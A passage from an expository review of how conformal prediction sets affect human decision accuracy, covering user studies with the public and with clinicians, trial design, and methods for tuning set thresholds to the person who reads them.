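The sets did not reliably save time. They left people fewer labels to consider, but people also had to read the sets. On names, people with conformal sets were much faster than people in either other group (d = 0.9 in both comparisons, p < 0.0001). On objects, they had the lowest average time, but the difference from people with no help could be chance (p = 0.07). On emotions, people with no help were fastest.

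### Where the gain came from

At the same coverage, conformal sets are shorter on average than top-3 lists, and their length varies with the model's confidence. To see how much each difference mattered, Cresswell and colleagues grouped the cases by the size of their conformal set. In every arm, including the one whose members never saw a set, accuracy was lower on cases with larger sets, so the cases that were hard for the models tended to be hard for people too. The conformal arm had its greatest advantage when the set contained a single label, where a top-3 list would have added two wrong labels to one that was probably right.

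Two follow-up experiments, with 150 new participants, fit this explanation. In one, Cresswell and colleagues kept the emotion classifier but built its sets with a poorly tuned version of RAPS, which raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They were about as accurate as before on sets of any given size, but they saw fewer sets with a single label. The fall of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.8, so chance could explain it.

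The other follow-up replaced the object classifier with CLIP ViT-B/32, a weaker model whose top label was right for 61.1% of the photographs, compared with 83.3% for the original. People were more accurate with the better model than with the weaker one, and the gain was much larger when they saw conformal sets than when they saw top-3 lists. Coverage rose by a similar amount with both, but the better model's conformal sets more often contained only one label, while its top-3 lists still had three.

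If sets with one label produce much of the gain, an obvious comparison is a system that always shows only the model's top label. Cresswell and colleagues did not test one. They compared conformal sets with top-3 lists, which are a fairly weak baseline when the top label is right 91.1% of the time, as it was for names. Their trial shows that a list of varying length beats a list of three, but not whether it beats a single suggestion.

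They also recorded how often people chose a label from the set or list in front of them.

| Task | Stated coverage | Chose from the top-3 list | Chose from the conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of the sets may have helped people see when to trust them. The close match between the last column and the stated coverage is weak evidence for this. Suppose the set misses the truth for 8 comments in 100, and a person goes outside the set for 8 comments. These may be the same 8, in which case the person has judged perfectly when to trust the sets. But if the person picked 8 comments at random, the set would be wrong for fewer than one of them on average. The participants had read that the sets were right 92% of the time, and may have gone outside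 them about 8% of the time for that reason.

People made most of their errors when the true label was in the set. The emotion sets contained the true label for 91.8% of comments, and people were right on 59.1%. So on at least 32.7% of comments, people chose a wrong label when the right one was in the set, which accounts for about four in five errors.

### When the model alone does better

On two of the three tasks, the model's top label was more accurate than the people who had its help. For emotions, the model was right 67.2% of the time, and people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time. For names, the model was right 91.1% of the time, and people in all three arms did worse. People were more accurate than the model only on objects, where the model was right 83.3% of the time and even unaided people did better.

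The classifiers for emotions and names had trained on examples from the same collections as the test cases, while CLIP had no such training on the object photographs. This probably explains part of the pattern. For example, one comment in the trial reads "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you". Its set contained admiration, approval and optimism, and the official answer is optimism. A reasonable person could defend any of the three, and a model trained on thousands of comments labelled under the same conventions has a large advantage over a person who has seen 20. On such a task, lower accuracy partly reflects disagreement with the people who made the labels. This explanation is weaker for names, where most of the answers are matters of fact.

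Whether help from a person improves on the model depends on two rates. Let m be the model's accuracy, f the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The person and model together beat the model alone only if

(1 − m) × f > m × s.

If the model is right 80% of the time and the person corrects half of its errors, the person can get wrong up to 12.5% of the cases the model gets right before becoming less accurate than the model alone. If the model is right 97% of the time, the limit is about 1.5%. On the emotion task, people must have gotten wrong at least 12% of the cases the model got right, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

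CLIP dates from 2021 and RoBERTa from 2019. As models improve, the condition gets harder to meet, and more tasks will resemble the emotion and name tasks. Better models also produce more sets with only one label, so people more often see a single suggestion. The 2024 trial does not show that a person with a set is the most accurate arrangement available today. It does support using sets where a person has to make the decision anyway, for example for legal reasons, because the alternative there is a person without help. Sets also remain promising where the person knows something the model does not, or where the data differ from the model's training data.

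### Higher trust without higher accuracy

The first study by Babbar and colleagues, in 2022, compared sets with a single suggestion. They showed 30 people on Prolific 18 small photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Half of the people saw the model's top label and half saw a RAPS set with a miss rate of 10%. Accuracy was 0.76 in both groups, but the people who saw sets gave the model higher ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their trust in it at 8.0, against 5.9 in the other group (p < 0.001), and the usefulness of its predictions at 6.9, against 5.4 (p = 0.003).

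On the easiest third of the photographs, people with sets were more confident in their answers (8.8 against 7.9) and slightly less accurate (0.87 against 0.90), though the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. This is a reason not to judge a decision aid by how people feel about it. Higher trust is useful only if people trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

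The study's main weakness is how the photographs were chosen. Babbar and colleagues picked six at each of three levels of difficulty, and made sure that two of each six had a wrong top label but a set containing the right one. They note that this is consistent with the model's accuracy of about 65%, which implies that the top label was right for the other 12 photographs. The sets therefore contained the right label for all 18, although a 10% miss rate would lead one to expect one or two misses. In a random sample, sets with 90% coverage would contain the right label in only about 70% of the cases where the top label was wrong, but here they did so in every such case. The selection therefore voided the coverage guarantee and biased the comparison in favour of the sets.

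The sets' failure to improve accuracy is therefore a little surprising. The most likely explanation is that the study was too small. With 15 people in each group, a real effect of 0.5 standard deviations has only about a one-in-four chance of reaching significance in a two-sided test, so equal averages are weak evidence that the two displays are equally good.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, criticise the study's size too, and ran a preregistered experiment with 600 people. At the end, they asked participants how much of their possible $8 earnings they would give up to have the same help again. The averages were $1.78 for conformal sets, $1.84 for a top-10 list and $1.70 for a single label. These are too close to tell apart, even though people with sets had earned slightly more from the help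 than the others had. Sets improved accuracy a little but people did not value them more, the reverse of what Babbar and colleagues had found.

### Long sets and damaged photographs

Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with 1,000 possible labels. Their classifier, a Wide ResNet (a 2016 design), gave the right top label for 82.5% of ordinary photographs. They divided participants into four equal groups, which saw either no predictions, the top label, a top-10 list, or a RAPS set with a miss rate of 5%. The top label and the top-10 list included the model's probabilities, while the set listed its labels in order without probabilities. Participants could answer with any label, which they could find by typing or by browsing a tree of categories.

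Each person labelled 16 photographs. Four were ordinary, and the other 12 had strong artificial blur, snow or frost added. The altered photographs are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different population than the classifier's training and calibration data, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to them. Half of the photographs in each class were easy for the model and half were hard. Zhang and colleagues also balanced the photographs between those with relatively short sets and those with longer ones.

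Overall, people were right 41% of the time with no help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top-10 list and 66% with the set. The results differed greatly between kinds of photograph. On easy ordinary photographs, people did no better with sets than with the other displays. The next table shows results for other groups.

| Photographs | Average set | Truth in top-10 list / set | Accuracy: top label | Accuracy: top-10 list | Accuracy: set |
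| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 labels | 100% / 90% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 16.6 labels | 100% / 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 labels | 60% / 90% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 90.8 labels | 20% / 90% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

When the model's top label was right, as it was for all the easy altered photographs, showing more labels only gave people more wrong options to choose from. On hard ordinary photographs, people shown sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reading so many labels, although photographs with longer sets are also harder to label. Even on these hard photographs, 60% of the errors made by people shown sets occurred when the true label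 was in the set.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence in favour of sets, but comparison with the no-help arm shows that sets measurably improved accuracy in only one of them. On the hard altered photographs with shorter sets, unaided people were right 23.6% of the time, and sets nearly doubled their accuracy. On those with longer sets, of 91 labels, unaided people were right 52.2% of the time, about as often as people with a set and far more often than people with a top-10 list. The list contained the correct label for only 20% of those photographs, and people who relied on it did worse than they would have done by ignoring it.

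Oddly, unaided people did twice as well on the photographs with the longer sets. Each group had only ten photographs, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the model. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between photographs within a group, so its margins of error understate how much the results could change with a different ten photographs in each group.

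The results were also mixed when people with sets were compared with the model alone. On ordinary photographs, both were right 73% of the time. On altered ones, people with sets were right 63% of the time, the model 52% and unaided people 38%. This is complementarity, meaning that people and the model together do better than either alone. The gain came from a selection with equal numbers of easy and hard photographs, and its size would change with a different mix.

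### Why the two trials disagree

Cresswell and colleagues concluded that conformal sets are more useful than fixed lists, while Zhang and colleagues concluded that the answer depends on the photographs. Most of the disagreement comes from the length of the sets. In the first trial, conformal sets had the advantage of being shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 labels compared with fixed lists of three. In the second, they were at a disadvantage because they averaged about 34 labels over the whole experiment, compared with a fixed list of ten.

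Zhang and colleagues selected photographs in a way that made the sets longer than usual. Among 25,000 ordinary test photographs, 56% had a set with at most one label, but the study used relatively few of these because the researchers wanted equal numbers of easy and hard photographs with long and short sets. They also removed unsuitable photographs by hand, such as those with a wrong official label.

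Zhang and colleagues showed the model's probabilities with the top label and the top-10 list, but not with the set. Choosing among ten labels is easier when one is marked 92%, so the missing probabilities may partly explain why sets did poorly on easy photographs. Cresswell and colleagues withheld probabilities and ranking from everyone, so only the choice of labels differed.

Fixed lists and sets had similar coverage in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, but on Zhang and colleagues' hard altered photographs the sets contained the correct answer far more often. The sets' advantage there may come from higher coverage alone, which a long enough fixed list would also have. Set coverage averaged 95% on the photographs in the experiment but was about 80% over all test photographs with the same alterations, so the experiment made the sets look a little better than they are.

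The results agree on hard ordinary photographs. When sets averaged 8 labels, people who saw them were about ten percentage points more accurate than people who saw the top-10 list, although the margins of error overlap. Together, the trials suggest that sets help when they are short and the person has real doubt about the answer, and they provide little support for showing someone 50 labels.

### Tests with clinicians

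The participants in these trials were all ordinary members of the public. Trained people might gain less from a set because they already know which labels are plausible, or they might gain more because they can tell the labels in the set apart.

Doctors are used to lists of possible diagnoses, which they call differentials. A diagnostic tool that displays the three most likely skin conditions gives only a top-k list, though it can look just like a conformal predictor. A study of such a tool provides evidence about lists as a form of advice, but little about the value of calibrated coverage.

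In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists advice on interpreting electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One group received a single suggested finding and the other a set of possible findings. The set improved diagnostic accuracy, with an effect size of 0.53 for complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. Textual explanations of the advice also improved accuracy when they fitted the case (effect size 0.62).

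These effects are about as large as those in the trial with the public, and they were measured against a single suggestion, a comparison that trial lacked. This was a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which researchers simulate the system instead of running a finished one. It supports the idea that cardiologists can use a short set well, but it doesn't show whether a working conformal predictor would supply sets of that quality.

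Work on cervical cell samples gives some reason to doubt that prediction sets improve people's decisions. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave each image. Three conformal methods, each applied to three neural networks, produced sets that reliably included the true class but often added classes the experts considered unlikely. A pathologist who sees unlikely classes beside the correct one may well stop reading the sets.

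*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) describes a randomized experiment on deferral in which clinicians saw either all of a model's predictions or a version that hid some of them. Patients could have several conditions at once, and the model withheld its prediction for some of them. Hiding predictions reduced the harm that inaccurate ones did to diagnoses and treatment decisions, but it also changed the balance between false positives and false negatives. Telling doctors that the model has no answer is evidently a kind of advice too, and doctors told this may not decide as they would without a model.

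Other studies of doctors address related questions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared formats for explaining a diagnosis in a randomized experiment with radiologists that produced 2,020 assessments (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). A registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco will test whether showing clinicians a model's uncertainty, or updating its output as information arrives, improves accuracy and trust. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) presents a conformal system for radiologists and describes a randomized trial with both novices and experts as necessary before clinical use.

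### Designing a test

A trial of conformal sets needs at least three comparison arms, in which people get no help, the model's top label or a fixed list. It also needs the model's accuracy alone on the same cases, which is easy to compute. If the choice is between sets and deferral, the trial should add a deferral arm, where the model answers some cases and the person answers the rest, with the same notice that the real system would give. The score for that arm should include the cases that the person never saw. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* compares sets with calibrated probabilities as information for a decision, which suggests adding an arm with probabilities and no set.

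Cresswell and colleagues matched coverage by calibrating the sets to the miss rate of the fixed list, and that method works well here. The match is worth checking on the test cases, and both coverage figures are worth publishing. If the trial includes altered or unusual cases, the match has to hold on those too, or the comparison will mix the effect of coverage with the effect of varying length. Everything else on the screen, such as probabilities, ranking and sample pictures, should be the same in both arms.

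Drawing test cases at random keeps the coverage guarantee valid and includes easy cases as often as they occur in practice. A researcher who wants more hard cases can draw at random within each level of difficulty, then weight the results by how common each level is in practice. Suppose hard cases make up 20% of a clinic's work but half of a trial, and doctors get 60% of the hard cases and 95% of the easy ones right. Their unweighted accuracy in the trial would be 77.5%, but their accuracy in the clinic would be 88%. Drawing different cases for each person from a large pool also keeps the result from depending on a few cases.

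**Instructions.** Cresswell and colleagues told participants in their trial, on screen, that there was "a 92% probability" that the answer was in the set. This sounds like the probability for the case at hand, but the guarantee is an average over all cases. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) finds the same confusion in a medical commentary that expresses hope for reliable advice for each individual patient. It would be more accurate to tell people that the right answer was in the set for about 92 of every 100 past cases. Researchers should also check coverage separately for short and long sets, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did.

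Researchers should record the time spent on each case and name it as an outcome before the trial begins. If sets make people slower as well as more accurate, part of the improvement may come from the extra time spent looking, which people could do without a model. Payment also matters, because Cresswell and colleagues paid participants mostly a fixed amount, which gave them a reason to finish quickly, while a doctor with patients waiting has different incentives.

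**Number of people.** The usual formula for comparing two arms is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where n is the number of people per arm and d is the smallest effect worth detecting. The value z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. The value z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and is 0.842 for 80%. For an effect of 0.5, this gives 2 × 6.18 / 0.25, or about 50 people per arm, the number that Cresswell and colleagues used.

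| Smallest effect worth detecting (d) | People per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 138 |
| 0.4 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 26 |

A two-sided test, which also looks for harm, needs 63 people per arm for an effect of 0.5. It seems worth recruiting that many to test a decision aid, since the top-10 list in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did harm. To choose their own sample size, they instead ran a pilot with 30 people, simulated larger trials by drawing repeatedly from its responses, and picked the size at which the 95% intervals for accuracy were less than ten points wide.

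In the formula, n is the number of people, not the number of answers, because one person's answers are not independent. Giving each person more cases still reduces the number of people needed. In the emotion task, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. The random selection of 50 comments would alone produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, even if everyone were equally skilled. Detecting the observed difference of 3.7 points would take about 71 people per arm with 50 comments each, or about 49 with 100 comments each.

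Recruiting 50 cardiologists per arm is much harder than recruiting 50 people on Prolific. A crossover design needs fewer doctors because each one judges some cases with sets and others without, in random order, which removes differences in skill between doctors from the comparison. With the figures from the emotion task and 100 comments per person, about 45 people in total would be enough, compared with nearly 100 in two separate arms. This estimate assumes that everyone gains equally from the sets, and that people don't apply what they learned from using sets to later cases without them.

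## Choosing the coverage rate for the person who will use the sets

None of the trials with the public looked for the miss rate α that would make people most accurate. A designer who cares about people's decisions can tune α. The best value depends on the classifier, who will read the sets, and which mistakes that person tends to make.

### Why the highest coverage is not the best

Under strict use, where the person must answer from the set, accuracy is the product of two factors:

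accuracy = coverage × P(the person picks the true label, given that the set contains it).

A lower miss rate raises coverage but lengthens the sets, which usually makes the true label harder to pick out. The table shows the result for two invented doctors. "Success" is the second factor in the formula.

| Coverage | Generalist's success | Generalist's accuracy | Specialist's success | Specialist's accuracy |
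| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.792 | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| 95% | 0.88 | **0.836** | 0.96 | 0.912 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.828 | 0.97 | 0.873 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.776 | 0.98 | 0.784 |

The generalist is most accurate at 95% coverage. Lowering coverage improves accuracy as long as success rises by a larger proportion than coverage falls. Going from 99% to 95% cuts coverage by about 4% of its value and raises success by 10%. Lowering it further to 90% cuts coverage by 5.3% and raises success by only 4.5%, so accuracy drops.

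The specialist does best at 99% coverage, because shorter lists barely help someone who rarely confuses the diagnoses. If the clinic used the generalist's best setting for everyone, the specialist would lose about three percentage points.

The formula also puts a ceiling on what sets can do, since accuracy under strict use can never exceed coverage. A doctor who is right 95% of the time alone is bound to get worse with sets that have 90% coverage, however short they are. (If the system shows the full list whenever a set is empty, coverage here has to include those full lists.)

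Straitouri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten labels. As α increased, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. When the simulated person was more accurate alone, the best α was smaller and the sets were longer.

### Predicting accuracy from a person's past mistakes

Trying every possible α on people would be expensive, but at most n values need to be tried, because the threshold is always one of the n calibration scores. The hospital with 19 calibration patients has 19 possible thresholds, which correspond to α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Any α in between produces the same sets as one of these.

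Straitouri and colleagues predict the person's accuracy for each threshold from a record of how the person answers without help. The record takes the form of a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, how often the person chooses each possible answer. They combine it with a multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options. In this model, the chance of picking the true label y from a set S that contains it is

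C(y, y) / (sum of C(y, z) over all labels z in S),

where C(y, z) is the share of cases with true label y in which the unaided person answers z. The model removes the answers that the set rules out and scales up the rest in proportion.

Suppose that, when a patient has pneumonia, a doctor working alone says pneumonia 70% of the time, bronchitis 20%, heart failure 2%, and one of the other seven diagnoses 8%. The model then predicts the following:

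| Set shown to the doctor | Predicted chance of picking pneumonia |
| --- | --- |
| Pneumonia and bronchitis | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 78% |
| Pneumonia and heart failure | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.02) = 97% |
| Every diagnosis except bronchitis | 0.7 / 0.8 = 88% |

Of the two sets with two labels, the one that includes bronchitis is much harder, even harder than a set of nine labels. Set size is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, and a designer who minimises the average size may be shortening the wrong sets.

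The search for α then has three steps.

1. For each of the n thresholds, build the sets for a second collection of labelled cases, which Straitouri and colleagues call the estimation set.
2. Average the predicted chance of a right answer over these cases, counting zero whenever the set omits the true label.
3. Subtract a margin of error from each average, and choose the threshold with the highest lower bound.

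If the estimation set also has n cases, the margin is √(ln(n/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that any of the n margins is too small. With n = 1,200 and δ = 0.1, this is 6.3 percentage points. The margin is the same for every threshold, so in practice the search picks the threshold with the highest average. The lower bound matters for the proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold is within two margins of the best one. Two margins are 12.5 points here, which is a weak guarantee, but in the simulations the chosen threshold was very close to the best. The search also needed little data. Averaged over simulated people and tasks with ten labels, sets built with 160 cases in each collection raised accuracy by 47.6% relative to working alone, and those built with 1,200 raised it by 48.7%.

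### Results with simulated choosers

Straitouri and colleagues tested the search on CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs in ten categories and about 50 answers from people for each photograph. They used 1,500 photographs for calibration and 1,500 for estimation. The average person was right 94.7% of the time. The three classifiers date from 2016 and 2017.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Person with best top-k list (simulated) | Person with tuned conformal sets (simulated) |
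| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PreResNet-110 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| DenseNet | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

Nobody in this experiment saw a set. The same logit model chose α and simulated people's answers, so the table mostly shows what would happen if the model were true. The drop in the person's error rate, from 5.3% to between 1.0% and 1.3%, would be impressive if it held for real people.

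The logit model makes a strong assumption, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, that adding or removing other options does not change the relative odds of two labels. In the example, the doctor's odds of choosing pneumonia over bronchitis stay at 7 to 2 whatever else is on the list. Experiments on human choice have found many exceptions. A doctor who would have wrongly said "asthma" may well switch to bronchitis when asthma is missing, rather than choose among the remaining labels in their original proportions.

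To see how much this matters, Straitouri and colleagues simulated people who sometimes switched to a wrong label still in the set when the set ruled out their answer. In the most extreme version, they always switched to a wrong label if the set contained one, so a set could help only when it contained a single label. Simulated people still did better on CIFAR-10H with the sets than without them, because the classifiers were accurate enough to produce many sets containing only the correct label. The result would be less reassuring for a task with few single-label sets.

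The model is also weak because it treats all cases with the same true label as equally hard. Classifiers tend to produce long sets for cases that people find hard too, as Cresswell and colleagues saw in their trial. A model that uses a doctor's average rate of confusing pneumonia with bronchitis will therefore underestimate the difficulty of the hard cases. Straitouri and colleagues also tried a version that separates cases by difficulty, which seems sensible if there are enough past answers to estimate it.

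### What tuning does to the coverage guarantee

The usual guarantee about average coverage requires choosing α without looking at the calibration data. The search breaks this condition because the thresholds it compares are calibration scores.

Suppose a doctor does best with a threshold of about 0.83. At the hospital, this is the 18th of 19 scores in ascending order, so the search returns α = 0.10. If the 19 patients had been easier to classify, 0.83 might have been the highest score. The search would then have returned α = 0.05, raising the nominal coverage from 90% to 95%, even though the threshold and the true coverage would be the same. The proof of the guarantee requires the position k to be chosen in advance, but here k depends on the scores.

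Straitouri and colleagues replace the average guarantee with a guarantee that, given enough calibration data, the coverage of a particular threshold is probably within a chosen tolerance of 1 − α. When they search for a threshold, this has to hold for all the candidates at once, which takes more data than for a single one. The guarantee about the person's accuracy does not depend on coverage and would hold for any finite list of ways to build sets, provided the estimates of that accuracy are sound.

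To restore the average guarantee, a designer can choose α first and then recompute the threshold from fresh calibration cases. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, since Straitouri and colleagues found that the best α varied little between calibration sets.

### Learning from real answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez dropped the logit model in their later work. Their system shows people sets built with different thresholds, records whether they answer correctly, and gradually concentrates on the thresholds that work best. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying to play them. Each threshold is a machine, and a correct answer pays 1.

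The standard measure of such a method is its regret, the expected number of right answers lost by not using the best threshold from the start. An ordinary bandit method tries each threshold separately, so with hundreds of thresholds it wastes many cases on bad ones. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce this waste by using one answer to infer what would have happened with other thresholds. They can do this because conformal sets are nested, so for any one case, the set from a smaller α contains every label in the set from a larger α.

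It also requires an assumption about people, which has two versions. Both compare a set that contains the true label with a larger set that includes all of its labels.

- **Interventional monotonicity** is about averages. On any given case, people are at least as likely to be right with the smaller set as with the larger one.
- **Counterfactual monotonicity** is about one person on one occasion. Anyone who was right with the larger set would also have been right with the smaller one, and anyone who was wrong with the smaller set would also have been wrong with the larger one.

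Counterfactual monotonicity implies the version about averages, but the reverse is not true. Suppose 80 of 100 doctors would be right with a set of five diagnoses and 85 with a set of three. The version about averages holds here because more doctors are right with the shorter set. But if four of the 80 would be wrong with the shorter set (perhaps because one of the dropped diagnoses reminds them of the right one), counterfactual monotonicity fails for those four.

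Researchers can test the averages by giving different people different sets. In data from a large human study with noisy photographs, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy photographs. They had too few answers per photograph to check each one separately, so they checked groups of similar difficulty. Nobody can test the counterfactual version directly, because a person who has answered a case with one set cannot answer it afresh with another.

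These assumptions are weaker than the logit model. In the logit formula, removing a wrong label never increases the denominator, so the model implies interventional monotonicity. The model also determines exactly how much the person gains, which the monotonicity assumptions do not.

### One round of the search

The method is called counterfactual successive elimination. Suppose seven thresholds are left to compare. For the first patient, they would give sets of one to seven diagnoses, and the true diagnosis is third in the classifier's ranking.

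1. The system uses the middle threshold, so the doctor sees four diagnoses. She picks the right one. By counterfactual monotonicity, she would also have been right with three. The sets of one and two omit the true diagnosis, so under strict use she would have been wrong. One answer has given a result for four thresholds.
2. Three thresholds remain, the ones that would have given the first patient five, six and seven diagnoses. The system uses the middle one for the second patient. The set contains the true diagnosis, but the doctor picks a wrong one. She would also have been wrong with the longer set from the loosest threshold, so two more thresholds have a result.
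3. The third patient gets a set from the last remaining threshold.

Three patients have given a result for each of seven thresholds. An ordinary method would have needed seven patients. If the first doctor had been wrong even though her set contained the true diagnosis, the system would have marked all the longer sets as wrong too. If her set had omitted the true diagnosis, the system would have marked all the shorter sets as wrong. Each answer settles at least about half of the remaining thresholds, so a full round takes roughly log₂ n patients instead of n.

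After each round, the system computes the average accuracy for each threshold, with a margin of √(2 ln T / r), where T is the total number of cases planned and r is the number of results for that threshold. It drops any threshold whose average plus margin is below another threshold's average minus margin. Then it starts another round with the remaining thresholds.

With n thresholds to choose from, the regret of an ordinary bandit method after t cases is at most of the order of √(n t log T), while that of counterfactual successive elimination is at most of the order of √(t log n log T). The second bound replaces n with its logarithm, which Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call an "exponential improvement". With 120 thresholds, the square root of n is about 11 and the square root of log₂ n is about 2.6, so the second bound is roughly four times smaller. Both bounds leave out constant factors,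 so this ratio is only a rough indication of the actual reduction in regret.

### How well it worked

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez already had people's answers for every set that 120 calibration photographs could produce, so they could replay the search without recruiting anyone new. They ran each of six methods over 1,080 photographs, 30 times. Two were standard bandit methods, successive elimination and UCB1, which always uses the threshold with the highest upper limit on its accuracy. Two more added the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity. The last two used only inferences that don't need this assumption, such as that a person must be wrong when the set omits the correct answer.

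The two methods with counterfactual monotonicity had clearly the lowest regret, and UCB1 with this addition did best. That version has no proven bound, because nobody knows in advance how many thresholds each answer will settle. People were also more accurate with the thresholds these methods found than with the threshold from the earlier logit search. This is better evidence than the CIFAR-10H simulation because the answers came from real people, though it comes from one task with one classifier.

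The elimination rule is conservative. With 120 thresholds and 1,080 cases, it guarantees each surviving threshold at least 154 results, which gives a margin of up to 30 points on either side. At a 30-point margin, it can drop a threshold only if its observed results are at least 60 points worse than another's. This is probably part of why UCB1 did better, since UCB1 can choose a promising threshold more often long before it can rule out the others.

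Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested what happens when the assumption fails. For a given photograph, they shuffled people's right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the true label, which removed any advantage of smaller sets. Even when they did this for every photograph, the threshold found by the modified UCB1 gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

This would be difficult to use at a clinic because the system needs the true answer after every case, and a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm or may never be confirmed. Some patients would also be diagnosed using sets from poor thresholds while the system is learning, so it seems better to run the search on old cases first. If the system shows the full list in place of an empty set, the sets are no longer nested. The method then counts a doctor as wrong when her set would have been empty, although she might have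 been right with the full list. Restricting the search to thresholds that rarely produce empty sets would mostly avoid this.

### Sets that no threshold can produce

Both searches look for the best threshold, on the assumption that the best sets are conformal. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption is often false. With the usual scores, a conformal set always consists of the top labels in the classifier's ranking, without skipping any, so it can't contain the first and third labels without the second. If the second label is the one that confuses the person, leaving it out might be better.

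Their example has three labels, with true probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which the classifier knows exactly. When label 1 is true, the person picks each of the three labels equally often. When label 2 or 3 is true, the person picks the correct label 60% of the time and label 1 otherwise.

| Set | Coverage | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1} | 40% | 0.40 |
| {1, 2} | 75% | 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.41 |
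| {1, 2, 3} | 100% | 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.49 |
| {2, 3} | 60% | 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 |

The best set leaves out the most probable label. The person loses every case in which label 1 is true, but was going to lose most of those anyway, and now gets all the others right. No conformal predictor with an ordinary score can produce this set. (Straitouri and colleagues had earlier described a variant with two thresholds, which also removes labels that the classifier rates unusually highly. They suggested it for classifiers with low accuracy.)

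Such a set would be hard to defend to a patient, or to a doctor who must choose from it. The example proves that accuracy and coverage can diverge, but a designer might reasonably insist that every set include the classifier's top label.

#### Why finding the best set is hard

With ten diagnoses, there are only 1,023 possible sets, and a computer can check them all for each patient. The number doubles with every extra diagnosis, so checking every set soon becomes impossible. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no general shortcut. A fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

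The proof uses the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Each point represents a label, and two labels are connected if the person never confuses them. If all L labels are equally probable, a group of k labels that the person never confuses gives an accuracy of k/L, since the person is right whenever the true label is in the group. Finding the most accurate set therefore means finding the largest such group, which is known to be NP-hard.

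Even finding a set guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best one is hard. Showing only the most probable label gives an accuracy of at least 1/L, which is within a factor of L of the best set's accuracy. De Toni and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no fast method can guarantee much better unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. People's actual confusions may be much more regular than that worst case.

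#### A greedy method

De Toni and colleagues propose a method that builds each set one label at a time. It estimates the accuracy for any set by taking each label's predicted probability, multiplying it by the logit model's chance that the person would pick that label if it were true, and adding up the results. It then works as follows:

1. Take the k labels with the highest predicted probabilities, starting with k = 1.
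2. Starting from an empty set, add whichever of these labels raises the estimated accuracy most (or lowers it least), until all k are in.
3. Repeat for every k up to the full list, and keep the best set seen at any point.

Suppose a patient has pneumonia with probability 0.5, bronchitis with probability 0.3 and heart failure with probability 0.2. The doctor always recognises heart failure but guesses evenly between pneumonia and bronchitis if both are listed. The best conformal set is the full list, which gives an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.60. The greedy method starts with pneumonia (accuracy 0.50), adds heart failure (0.70), then adds bronchitis (0.60). It keeps pneumonia and heart failure because that set gives the highest accuracy.

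For each k, the last set the method builds is the top k labels, which is also the conformal set of that size. So its best set can never have a lower estimated accuracy than the conformal one. It can still miss the best possible set, as it does in De Toni and colleagues' example with three labels. There it starts with label 1, because that label alone gives the highest accuracy, and can never remove it. It returns all three labels, with an accuracy of 0.49, the same as conformal prediction.

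Such failures seem to have been rare in the experiments, since the greedy method matched an exhaustive search. The next table shows results on photographs in 16 categories with four levels of noise. The classifier was VGG-19, a 2014 design. The logit model again simulated people's answers, based on which categories real people had confused when they answered without help. The conformal column gives the best of four scores at each noise level.

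| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
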